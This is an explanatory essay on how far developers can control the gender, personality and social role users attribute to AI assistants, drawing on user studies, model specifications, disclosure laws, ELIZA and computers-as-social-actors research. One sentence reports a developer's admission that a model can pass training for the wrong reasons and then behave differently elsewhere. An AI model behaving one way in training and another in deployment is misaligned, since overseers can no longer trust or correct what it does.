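# Can developers control the persona users project onto AI assistants?

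## What users project onto an assistant and what a developer can set

Many users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come to think of them as having a gender, a personality or a social role such as adviser or friend, often when the developer never specified one. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. Researchers have looked for its source in the assistant's design, in the user, and in the conversation between them. How much a developer can control depends a good deal on which of these is the source.

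In an invented case, a company releases an assistant with no personal name, voice or stated gender. Three people ask it whether to accept a job in another city, and all three get an identical reply, a short list of pros and cons followed by a remark that the decision sounds hard. The first user tells a colleague that "he" laid it out like a consultant, and treats the list as expert opinion. The second says "she" was kind about it, and goes back that evening to talk some more, as if to a friend. The third says "it" made a decent checklist.

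Real users diverge in much the same way. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a chatbot for questions about menstrual health, one user hesitated because she was unsure of the chatbot's gender, and relaxed once a small cue in its language made her perceive it as female. Other users called it a "machine", a "robot" or "AI". Lai and Tang (2026), in *Beyond or within the binary*, interviewed twelve young people in China who use such systems daily. One felt he was talking to a male senior student or adviser who lectured him. Another, who used the AI for psychological support, compared it to a mother or an older sister, and a third saw no gender at all because he used it for formal work. But the twelve used several products for different tasks, so we can't tell from the interviews which differences came from the users and which came from the products.

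### Designed, expressed and perceived persona

It helps to distinguish three kinds of persona. The designed persona is the character a developer intends and sets through specifications, training, name, voice and interface. The expressed persona is the character shown in what the assistant says in a given conversation. The perceived persona is the gender, personality and social role that a user attributes to the assistant. In the job-offer case, the developer designed a neutral helper, the assistant replied with an orderly list with one sympathetic line, and users perceived it in three different ways.

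A model can present a different persona from the one its developer specified, even before any user forms an opinion of it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of language models, describes a test in which Google's Gemma 2 27B was instructed to act as a judge who follows legal principles and precedents. The model's reply instead introduced "Judge LawBot", an AI that emulates a judge.

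Researchers can measure the expressed persona without asking users, by counting human-like behaviours in an assistant's messages. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for four systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. First-person pronouns and validation of the user each appeared in more than half of the messages from all four systems. A company could have released an assistant that behaves this way even if it intended to build a plain tool.

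Users can also perceive a trait differently from how a model was instructed to express it. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had people chat with language models instructed to sound more or less masculine or feminine. One participant rated a partner with a "very feminine" instruction as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and so sounded "like my husband or brother". *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that varying a model's role and style of expression changed its perceived traits even when the personality specification stayed the same.

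### Projection

Projection is the part of the perceived persona that comes from the user's expectations and not from the assistant's design or output. Nobody observes it directly. The obvious way to study it is to hold the output fixed, as in the job-offer case, and see what differences remain in the persona that users perceive.

That method misses expectations that all users share. Because these don't vary between users, they look like properties of the assistant. The male default, the tendency to assume that a person or agent of unstated gender is male, could be one such expectation. So agreement among users is weak evidence that the assistant's design produced their perception.

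Developers can anticipate some of what users project. One of Lai and Tang's interviewees compared two Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek and Kimi, to a "science/engineering guy" and a "liberal arts girl", because DeepSeek gave him structured outlines and Kimi was better at polishing prose. He then admitted that the genders were his own stereotype. On the definition above, the difference in style is part of the output, and he projected the genders onto the chatbots. But a developer who knows the stereotype can predict the step from style to gender and write with it in mind. Other projections, such as the husband who likes martial arts, are not regular enough to plan around.

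### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers first pre-train a language model by running an enormous collection of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has no single character of its own and can continue a legal judgment, a love letter or a film script.

Post-training narrows this down. Developers train the model further on example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. People or an automatic grader then judge alternative replies, and training makes replies like the better ones more likely. The result is the Assistant, the character a language model is trained to enact in dialogues with users, though the idea that a model enacts a character is a theory with its own literature. The preference stage is also a point at which users' reactions can get back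 into the model.

Post-training builds the Assistant partly from what the model has already learned. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an older study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, identified features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. When someone asked the model about itself, the features that responded most strongly included one for text that refers to a robot or AI as "she", "her" or "his". This suggests that the character came partly from old stories about machines, though it is not evidence that the model's replies sounded gendered.

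The last method is the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company running the product places before the conversation. It doesn't change the model's parameters. The same model can be a terse coding helper in one product and a cheerful shop assistant in another, and the instructions can differ between conversations. A firm that builds on someone else's model may have no other way to influence what the model says.

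Developers also make choices outside the model, such as its avatar and marketing. Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance, has a cartoon female avatar, and one of Lai and Tang's interviewees described the image as a constant reminder that "this is a girl". Another noticed that the longer people used the chatbot, the more they forgot the picture. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion framing changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models.

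### Three questions about control

Controlling the perceived persona could mean shifting users' average perception, reaching a chosen target, or getting users to agree with one another about the persona. Developers may be able to do some of these but not others.

Suppose ten users rate an assistant on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), where 3 means neither, and the developer wants a 3. The ratings below are invented. The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean, so a larger one means users disagree more.

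| Version | Invented ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| First redesign | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Second redesign | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The first redesign moved the average in the right direction but missed the target, and users now disagree roughly twice as much as before. A developer who looked only at the average would report progress. The second redesign's average is exactly on target, yet no user perceives the assistant as neutral. Hitting the target on average therefore means little without the evidence in the third column.

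Fadaei and colleagues' experiment is the closest real counterpart. They recruited 1,060 American adults, who each had five three-minute text chats with one of three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5) and knew they were talking to an AI. The system prompt for each chat contained a number from 0 to 6 on the scale in the table, and the participant rated the model on the same scale afterwards.

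The mean rating rose at every step, from 1.76 under the "very masculine" instruction to 4.27 under "very feminine". But the mean ratings spanned only about two and a half points, while the instructions spanned six. The instruction to be neither masculine nor feminine produced a mean of 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. The standard deviation stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 throughout, which is a lot of disagreement on a seven-point scale.

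Some of the shortfall at the two ends probably comes from the limits of the scale. On a scale that stops at 0, a person who disagrees with a 0 can only choose a higher number, so disagreement pulls the mean towards the middle. Fadaei and colleagues add that people may mean different things by "slightly" and "very", and that a prompt label is not an objective benchmark. The miss at the midpoint is much smaller, but it is harder to explain by the scale's limits because ratings there can err in both directions.

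The spread also reflects differences between conversations, not only between users, because everyone had a different one. In the study's pilot, which had 53 usable participants, a person's rating of one chat barely predicted their rating of the next. The intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when each person's ratings resemble one another, was 0.011. This suggests that participants didn't each have a fixed lean towards "he" or "she". The pilot was small, however, and the instruction changed at random from chat to chat, which would hide some consistency.

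The intervention was also deliberately light. The researchers gave the models no examples to imitate, did no extra training, and ruled out names and emojis. A developer who could give the assistant a voice and an avatar, and pay for post-training, might do better on the second question, and perhaps on the third.

### How researchers measure attribution

What users appear to project onto an assistant depends on how they are asked. The bluntest method is the forced choice, which has no neutral option, so every respondent must attribute something. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, showed people short videos of ChatGPT at work and asked some of them to choose between male and female; 75% chose male. In their next study, they let some participants answer "neutral", and 93% did, while 7% said male and nobody said female. The two studies used different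 videos, which may explain some of the gap, but the answer options probably explain most of it.

Wong and Kim left out the neutral answer because a midpoint lets people with a faint association hide it. That's a fair reason, but an equally fair concern is that people with no association at all must also pick a side. Their nearly random choices, tilted slightly by culture, then count as perceptions.

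A midpoint rating can mean that the assistant seems androgynous or genderless, that the respondent doesn't know, or that they would rather not stereotype. One of Fadaei and colleagues' participants chose the middle because men and women can both enjoy basketball. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) avoided part of this problem in its survey of 2,002 adults by offering "both male and female", "ungendered" and "unsure" as separate answers.

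Other methods avoid asking directly. Wong and Kim asked 400 people to give ChatGPT a human first name and say which gender the name suggests. Of the names that people assigned to a gender, 81% were male. The most popular name was Chad, which people may have chosen because it sounds like "ChatGPT", but the figure was still 78% without the names that begin with "Ch". A bigger limitation is that asking for a human name excludes the answer of the third user in the job-offer case, who says "it". Implicit tests try to detect associations that people may be unwilling to report, for instance by timing how quickly they pair a chatbot with male and with female words. These tests can pick up an association that the person would reject, so they don't quite measure belief.

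Pronouns in free text are another source. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans, of which 10% described a tool, 8% an assistant, 3% a teacher and 2% a friend. To score how human each metaphor made AI sound, they used a language model to estimate how likely each pronoun would be in place of "AI":

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

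"AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher". The formula adds "he" and "she" together, so it distinguishes people from things but not male from female. The score also depends on the language model's pronoun probabilities rather than a pronoun the respondent chose.

Researchers can study the social role people give an assistant by looking at their behaviour. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 825,000 exchanges that 300 users had donated from their own accounts. Using GPT-4o to label the messages, it found signs of anthropomorphism in 22.5% of those written by users. Behaviour doesn't always match self-report. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), the 52 people who donated their histories treated a model as an all-knowing authority on personal questions more often than they reported.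 People may also call a chatbot "he" when asked, yet treat it no differently. The literature review in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes the male default as robust, but notes that gender stereotypes often fail to activate in text-only chat.

Sometimes users form an image of an assistant only when an interviewer asks about it. One of Lai and Tang's interviewees came to describe her assistant as a female figure, but said that before the interview "I don't think I ever thought about it having an image".

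The choice of method most affects whether users appear to agree. Given two options, users appear to split three to one on ChatGPT, but given three, they are nearly unanimous. A developer can more safely measure whether a redesign moved the average, as long as users get the same question before and after. Even then, a shift would be hard to detect with a question that 93% of people answer "neutral".

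## The view that design decides what users perceive

People infer a persona from cues such as a voice, a name or an apology, and they do this with machines much as they do with a stranger on the phone. The developer chooses an assistant's cues, so if most users perceive a patient young woman who never takes offence, the developer created that persona, even if no one at the company intended to.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, made the best-known argument of this kind in its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after a stock reply that Apple's voice assistant Siri gave to users who insulted it. Siri and Amazon's Echo sounded female by default, and MIT Technology Review noted that people usually called the software "her". In UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director of gender equality, argued that "hardwired subservience"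 affects how people speak to female voices and sets a pattern for how women respond. According to SC Magazine, UNESCO wanted companies to stop making assistants female by default, look into a neutral "machine gender", and program assistants to discourage gendered insults. Real Homes reported that UNESCO also wanted devices to announce at the start that the user was talking to a machine.

The link between a female voice and users saying "her" is fairly direct, although the names Siri and Alexa also suggest a woman and may be part of the reason. An effect on how people treat women is much harder to show. *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which users frequently aimed gender-based slurs at assistants. That suggests perceived gender affects how people treat the machine, but it isn't evidence about how they then treat women.

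*Mirages*, a position paper by Abercrombie and colleagues, extends UNESCO's argument from voices to everything a dialogue system writes. It draws on a psychological theory by Epley and colleagues, which holds that people understand anything that behaves a bit like a person by starting from their own experience of being one, then correct themselves as they learn more. They are more likely to see something as human when they need to predict what it will do or when they are lonely. Developers don't control this tendency, but they do control how strongly a system's design encourages it. Abercrombie and colleagues think that a system seems human at the most basic level if it interacts, uses language and fills a role that a person used to fill. Every chatbot meets all three conditions. Each extra feature adds a little to the impression, and the effects build up.

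They also hold developers responsible for more than the cues built into a system. In their view, developers risk spreading stereotypes even by "simply leaving space" for users to gender it. This is a claim about responsibility, and it can be true even if design does not decide what users perceive.

### What each lever changes

A voice shapes more of a user's impression at once than any other cue. Abercrombie and colleagues review studies in which listeners infer height, weight, age, gender and traits such as dominance from a voice alone. Developers can't leave these traits unspecified, because every voice has a pitch and an accent. Google gave Duplex, its system for making phone calls, hesitations such as "um" and "uh", and people on the other end believed they were talking to a human. Such hesitations have an honest use, since they give the system time to work out its next step, but listeners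 take them as a sign of a person thinking.

Names have less influence on what users perceive, but they still have an effect in text. Anthropic refers to its model Claude as "it", but Claude is usually a man's name in English, and far more users see the name than see the documents in which the company chose the pronoun.

First-person and emotional language mostly affects how human, competent or likeable an assistant seems. In one experiment that *Mirages* cites, users found a system more intelligent and likeable when it seemed more sincere in accepting blame for its mistakes. In a 2021 survey of dialogue systems, about a quarter of the replies went further and implied human abilities or activities, such as eating or having a family. Some developers have trained their systems to avoid such language. Glaese and colleagues, for example, penalised theirs for appearing to have preferences, feelings,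 opinions or religious beliefs.

Some human-like phrases give users useful information, though. "I'm not sure, but" sounds like a person, and it also warns the user to check the answer. A developer who deletes such phrases to make the system seem less human may make it sound more certain than it should.

Character specifications are meant to define the whole designed persona in one place. Anthropic published the current form of its "constitution" for Claude in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that during training Claude uses the document's principles to critique and revise its own responses. Anthropic, quoted in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, called the document a description of "the kind of entity we would like Claude to be". The company lets firms that build on Claude give it another name and personality, but Claude is not supposed to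 deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. Some critics think the constitution itself invites projection. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, object to framing an AI system as something close to a person and to writing its possible consciousness and wellbeing into the rules.

OpenAI has moved in a different direction with its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool". The company published a reorganised Spec on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the new version drops most style rules and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". According to Cornelißen's (2026) summary of the changelog in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, style now follows users' preferences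 more closely. The deletions included whole sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious". The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also objected that the deleted sections were never matters of style. But a user who talks to a model that asks curious questions will probably call it curious, whether its developer treats curiosity as a value or as a matter of tone.

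A specification is best read as a statement of the designed persona, and is weak evidence about the persona users meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, so features such as memory and custom instructions can change what the user experiences. OpenAI also tries to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead, so the Spec may not match the current model. It admits that training sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

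Personality settings let users do part of the design. As of September 2026, ChatGPT offered a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users could also turn warmth, enthusiasm and emojis up or down, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* described. OpenAI's help page includes sample replies to a user who worries because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't answered. The Efficient reply begins "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly one begins "Probably. But that's not a moral failing". The Cynical one includes the remark that people "ghost their own laundry longer than that". Users might well take the Efficient persona for an analyst and the Friendly one for a friend. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* found that the controls worked instantly and could make ChatGPT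 sound like someone from HR or an overly dramatic friend.

None of the preset descriptions gives ChatGPT a gender, an age or a human name. The preset names have also become less like characters. According to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), the earlier names included "Cynic", "Robot", "Listener" and "Nerd", which are kinds of people or machines, while the current names are all adjectives.

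The samples also show that replies don't always match a style's label. OpenAI describes Professional as formal and precise, but its sample reply about a rainy day opens with "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here". OpenAI calls the default style "clear and neutral", but one of its samples announces a space game with a rocket emoji. By design, a style setting also doesn't apply to emails or code that a user requests, and a saved memory or an instruction in the conversation can override it.

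When users can choose an assistant's style in settings, each user may agree with the developer more often about its persona, because a user who has just picked Cynical will probably perceive a cynic. But users who pick different styles will agree with one another less.

Firms that build on someone else's model shape its persona through the system prompt. OpenAI's rules let these firms override most defaults, and let users do the same within the firm's limits. Tone and style are the easiest to change, because the model may infer a new style from context without an explicit instruction. For example, a user's request for a realistic pirate is enough to lift the default against swearing. Fadaei and colleagues found that the prompt can also shift perceived gender on average, though by much less than their instructions specified.

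Several parties can shape an assistant's persona, so it is less clear who "the developer" is than the design view requires. For example, OpenAI trains the model, a shop gives it a name and a cheerful tone, and the customer tells it to be brief. Companies still choose which options to offer, as a defender of the view could point out, but that gives them less control than choosing the persona itself.

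### Telling users that it is an AI

If cues create the persona, then fewer or plainer cues should weaken it. The smallest intervention is to tell users that they are talking to an AI. This can correct users who believe they are talking to a human. It is less clear whether it affects the gender, personality or role they perceive, because people can attribute all of these to something they know is a machine.

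*Mirages*, by Abercrombie and colleagues, cites psychological research for and against the idea that telling users an assistant is an AI makes them anthropomorphize it less. Epley and colleagues argue that knowledge corrects anthropomorphism, so a disclosure should help. But Kim and Sundar found that anthropomorphism is mostly "mindless", an automatic response to cues and not a considered belief. A user who calls an assistant "she" without believing it is a woman has no false belief for a disclosure to correct. The two accounts are compatible if a disclosure works only when it tells the user something new, but most people who open ChatGPT already know that it is an AI.

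The limited evidence on chatbots fits this. Participants in Fadaei and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI, but their ratings of its gender still changed with the prompt and varied widely. This shows that disclosure doesn't remove the effect, but because all the participants knew, the experiment can't show how much disclosure reduced it. Users can also be attached to a chatbot despite disclosure. ChatGPT had never posed as a person, yet Axios reported that users who had grown attached to its personality openly rebelled when OpenAI changed it.

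For a long time, systems could not reliably disclose that they were machines. Gros and colleagues collected many ways of asking whether one is talking to a machine, including indirect ones such as "I'm a man, what about you?" In 2021, research systems and commercial voice assistants mostly failed to answer such questions truthfully. Systems also need to answer truthfully when a user follows up with "Are you sure?" or "But you sound so real".

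Lawmakers have mostly relied on disclosure anyway. California's bot law of 2018 made it unlawful to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence an election. Newer laws deal with companion chatbots, which are products built for ongoing social or emotional relationships:

| Law | Who gets a notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | All users | At the start of an interaction (at most once a day is required), then at least every three hours if it continues |
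| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Any user, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human | No fixed interval |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users the operator knows to be minors | At least every three hours by default, with a suggestion to take a break |

The European Union's AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

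These rules don't restrict most of the perceived persona. A company can give its companion a woman's name, a flirtatious manner and an invented childhood, and still comply by stating at the required times that she is not human. The interval between these statements is also long compared with the time people take to form impressions. Participants in Fadaei and colleagues' study could rate their partner's gender after three minutes.

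Repeated reminders might even do harm. Lonely people are among those most likely to hold long conversations with a companion, and according to Epley and colleagues' theory they are also more prone to anthropomorphise. They generally know that the chatbot isn't human, so a notice saying so gives them no new information about it. But the notice may remind those who turned to a chatbot because nobody else was available how alone they are. Users might also resent the notice and come to treat the character as a friend whom the company keeps interrupting. Finding out how often either happens would require experiments with users who are already attached to a chatbot, rather than people who have just started using one.

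The case for reminders is stronger when users are mistaken. In a study that *Mirages* cites, Andries and Robertson found that children overestimate how intelligent voice assistants are and are unsure whether the assistants have feelings. California's stricter rule for minors makes some sense for this reason, although a child who is told that a chatbot is artificial may still wonder whether it can be sad.

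### Plainer wording

Abercrombie and colleagues also show what a reply might look like without human-like phrasing. A user asks a chatbot whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. In the original reply, the chatbot denies having a body, experiences or emotions, but still uses "I" three times, once in "I understand". The rewritten version uses "generative language models" as the subject and refers to "the data used to develop this model" instead of the model's understanding.

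The example shows that disclosure and plain wording are different interventions, and that a disclaimer can itself contain cues. But it is only an illustration, which the researchers didn't test on users. The effect would probably be modest, because the rewritten system still interacts, uses language and fills a human role, the three basic conditions in their account. They also cite a test in which crowd workers judged utterances from nine systems, and all but one, a strictly task-based system, seemed anthropomorphic. A single system is thin evidence, but it suggests that what an assistant will talk about may matter more than its phrasing, since a booking system that can't discuss sunshine doesn't have to explain that it has no skin.

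Developers also have little commercial reason to use this plain style, because human-like systems increase engagement and satisfaction. Of ChatGPT's personality settings, Efficient comes closest to it, and that setting is optional.

Plain wording can also influence the gender users perceive. One of Lai and Tang's interviewees thought DeepSeek seemed male because of its structured outlines. A developer who removes warm language and leaves orderly lists could make the assistant seem less human but also more male. Anyone who tests plainer wording therefore needs to measure perceived gender separately from human-likeness, because an improvement in one could hide a change in the other.

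### Gender-ambiguous voices

UNESCO's idea of a "machine gender" has been tried a few times. The best-known example is Q, a synthetic voice that its makers presented as genderless. Listeners gendered it anyway, and *Mirages* cites it as a case where people apply a binary gender without any gender markers. That is slightly too strong, because Q's makers removed only the clear markers. The voice still has a pitch, which a listener can hear as a high man's voice or a low woman's.

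Users' ratings of an ambiguous voice can therefore average to the target even if no user's rating matches it, as with the second redesign in the table of invented ratings.

Another reason to make such voices is to represent non-binary people, who, as Abercrombie and colleagues point out, have almost no assistants that sound like them. They name SAM, a non-binary voice, as a rare exception. This aim is quite different from UNESCO's, because it requires users to perceive a non-binary speaker, whereas a "machine gender" is meant to stop them from perceiving a gendered speaker at all.

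For the second aim, it may be better to make the voice recognisably artificial than to adjust it between male and female. Wilson and Moore studied the voices of fictional robots, aliens and cartoon characters, and found that sound designers had altered them with creaks, echoes and breathiness to suit the character. Real products nearly always sound human. Wilson and Moore recommend adjusting mean pitch and shimmer (a small irregularity in loudness) so that listeners can hear that no person is speaking. This might make listeners less likely to assign the voice a gender, though many film robots with obviously mechanical voices are still called "he".

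### What fills the gap

Q illustrates the main objection to the design view, which is that when a developer removes a cue, users may supply their own, and it need not be neutral. Comparing voice assistants with early ChatGPT suggests the same. Siri and the Echo had female voices, and people called them "her". ChatGPT began as text with no voice or face, and most of Wong and Kim's participants who had to choose a gender for it chose male. The comparison is rough because the products differ in many ways besides voice, but it doesn't support the idea that removing a female cue makes users' perception gender-neutral.

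However, users don't always supply the traits a design leaves out. Nearly all of Wong and Kim's participants answered "neutral" when they had that option. If most users only faintly associate a bare text assistant with a persona, removing cues does reduce projection in ordinary use, and the objection describes what users do when forced to choose. Missing cues may matter more with a voice assistant, because users hear its pitch in every exchange.

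Defenders of the design view can reply that leaving a persona unspecified is also a design choice. If a company knows that users tend to choose male when they must assign a gender to a blank text assistant, and still leaves it blank, it has accepted a foreseeable result. Abercrombie and colleagues make a similar point when they hold developers responsible for "leaving space", but they concede that people may personify a system even if its developers avoid every human-like signal.

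The reply works as a claim about responsibility, but it is too broad as a claim about control. If both a cue and its absence count as design, no perception could ever count against the view. A fairer test is whether the same design leads different users to the same persona. Developers can foresee a tendency to call the assistant "he" across a thousand users, and can weaken or reverse it with a voice, but they have much less control over whether a particular user perceives the assistant as a lecturer, a mother or a machine.

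## The view that users bring the persona with them

Some psychologists think people carry habits from a lifetime of talking to other people into their conversations with machines. On this view, an assistant's cues only trigger these habits, and the user supplies most of the persona. That would explain how the same neutral list of pros and cons could seem to come from a consultant, a friend or a checklist.

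### ELIZA

The evidence goes back to ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created in 1964–66, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum explained how the program worked, partly so that readers would stop being impressed by it. The program scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could keep "hate", swap the pronouns and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. The largest dictionary anyone had tried held about 50 keywords.

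Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's best-known script to imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that users similarly credited ELIZA with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, all of which were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

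In Weizenbaum's sample conversation with ELIZA, a user who starts by complaining about men later tells the program that it resembles her father, that it isn't very aggressive and that it is afraid of her. Nothing in the script describes such a character, so she supplied it herself, although the script did steer her towards her family. The therapist role came from Weizenbaum, who noted that ELIZA worked best when people were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist.

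Weizenbaum also reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. They were mistaken, and a clear disclosure might have helped. A story from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* is better evidence for the view, because it involves someone who knew what ELIZA was. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

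These are anecdotes, and Weizenbaum thought the illusion had limits. Users keep a generous image of their conversation partner as long as they can interpret its replies to fit that image, and drop it when they have to make too many excuses. So even ELIZA's output limited what users could project onto it.

### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues at Stanford turned this sort of observation into a research programme called "computers are social actors". Its central claim, as stated in Nass and Moon's *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), is that people "mindlessly" apply social rules and expectations to computers. They do so automatically, without believing that the computer is a person. Reeves and Nass's *The Media Equation* (1996) offered an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially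 was a person, so people never needed a way to check.

Their method was simple. They took a published finding about how people treat one another, replaced "person" with "computer" in both the finding and the description of the experiment, and then ran the revised experiment.

People are more polite about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. To see whether this held for machines, researchers sat 22 experienced computer users, one at a time, in front of a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented twenty facts, gave a test and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Half the participants rated the computer on the same machine, and half on another machine across the room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their answers varied less. Afterwards, every participant denied having changed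 an answer to be polite to a computer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with spoken output, the difference appeared again but was no larger.

Politeness towards the programmer does not seem to explain the ratings. When Reeves and Nass asked, no participant reported having thought about a programmer. Participants who used two machines also assumed that the same person had programmed both, so politeness towards that person should have raised the ratings on either machine.

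Later studies used even subtler cues. In a dissertation on social reactions to voice assistants, Schneider describes an experiment in which a smartphone in a pink or blue sleeve displayed written arguments for one side of each of five social dilemmas. Participants rated the pink phone as more feminine and the blue one as more masculine. They also rated the blue phone as more competent and followed its advice more often. Labels could also assign a role to a device. Viewers found the same news footage more informative on a television labelled as a news set than on one labelled for both news and entertainment.

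### Male and female computer voices

The programme's best-known test of gender is *Are Machines Gender Neutral?* by Nass, Moon and Green (1997), an experiment with 40 participants. Each participant heard a "tutor" computer with either a male or a female recorded voice. It gave them ten facts about computers and technology and ten about love and relationships, which the researchers treated as stereotypically male and female topics respectively. The participants then took a quiz on a second computer. A third computer, the evaluator, also had a male or female voice and assessed how well the tutor had prepared them, always favourably. Finally, participants rated the tutor and the evaluator.

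In Schneider's account, the researchers found three stereotypes. Participants rated the tutor as more competent and likeable when a male voice praised it. They found a female-voiced evaluator less friendly than a male-voiced one, which the researchers attributed to people disliking women in a dominant role. They also thought the female-voiced tutor was more informative about relationships and the male-voiced tutor more informative about technology. Nass and Yen write in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that men and women stereotyped the computers alike, and that all said afterwards it would be ludicrous to assign a gender to a computer.

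The 1997 experiment had forty participants, a small sample for four combinations of tutor and evaluator voices. Recorded speakers also differ in more than gender, so one of them may just have sounded more authoritative. A study from 2000 addressed this second problem by using synthetic voices that differed only in pitch. Participants still trusted the lower voice more, and it had more influence on their decisions. But when other researchers adapted the 1997 experiment for smartphones, only the women rated the male-voiced phone as more competent.

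### Who projects more, and when

Users differ widely, which would be hard to explain if everyone responded to machines in this automatic way. *On Seeing Human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, addresses these differences with a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which Abercrombie and colleagues use in *Mirages*. One factor is people's knowledge of humans, which comes to mind first and takes effort to correct. The other two are the wish for company and the wish to predict and explain what an agent does.

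Applied to AI assistants, the part about knowledge implies that children and newcomers to chatbots will project more than people who know how a language model works. Anyone should project more when tired or in a hurry, because correcting a projection takes effort. It also suggests that the details come from the people a user knows best. This fits the participant in Fadaei and colleagues' experiment who heard "my husband or brother", and the interviewee who compared an AI to a mother or an older sister. The effect should weaken as users learn what chatbots are like. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposal that frequent users gradually build "human-media" scripts, which are habits for dealing with machines, in place of the habits they learned with people.

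Users' wish to predict and explain an assistant's behavior should matter most when the assistant surprises them, for instance when it refuses something it did yesterday or changes its manner after an update. It should matter less with a predictable device such as a kitchen timer. People who dislike uncertainty, or who depend on the assistant for something important, should be more affected. Reeves and Nass describe an animated character that vanished from the screen because of a bug, which upset users because they felt it had left in anger.

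The wish for company should make the same user project more at lonelier times, such as the first months in a new city. It also favours some roles over others, since someone who wants company has more use for a friend than for a consultant.

These influences can work against each other. A programmer who lives alone may know exactly how a language model works and still want someone to talk to. Months of use make an assistant more familiar and predictable, but they don't necessarily make the user less lonely. The theory therefore implies that users could come to disagree more about an assistant even if it doesn't change, because most would project less of a persona onto it over time while lonely users would not. A developer would have to follow the same users for months to find this out.

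The theory is better at predicting how human an assistant will seem than what kind of person it will resemble. For example, a user's loneliness doesn't explain why they would call an assistant "he" rather than "she", so the male default needs a separate explanation.

### The failed replication

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran the politeness experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts and questions. The original study had only about ten people in each condition and found a large difference. Heyselaar found none:

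| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, average rating | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication, average rating | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Original, spread of answers | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Replication, spread of answers | 2.2 | 2.1 |

This is a serious problem for the programme, because Reeves and Nass said the response was automatic and occurred in every group they tested. If the response comes from brains that evolved long ago, it should not have changed in thirty years.

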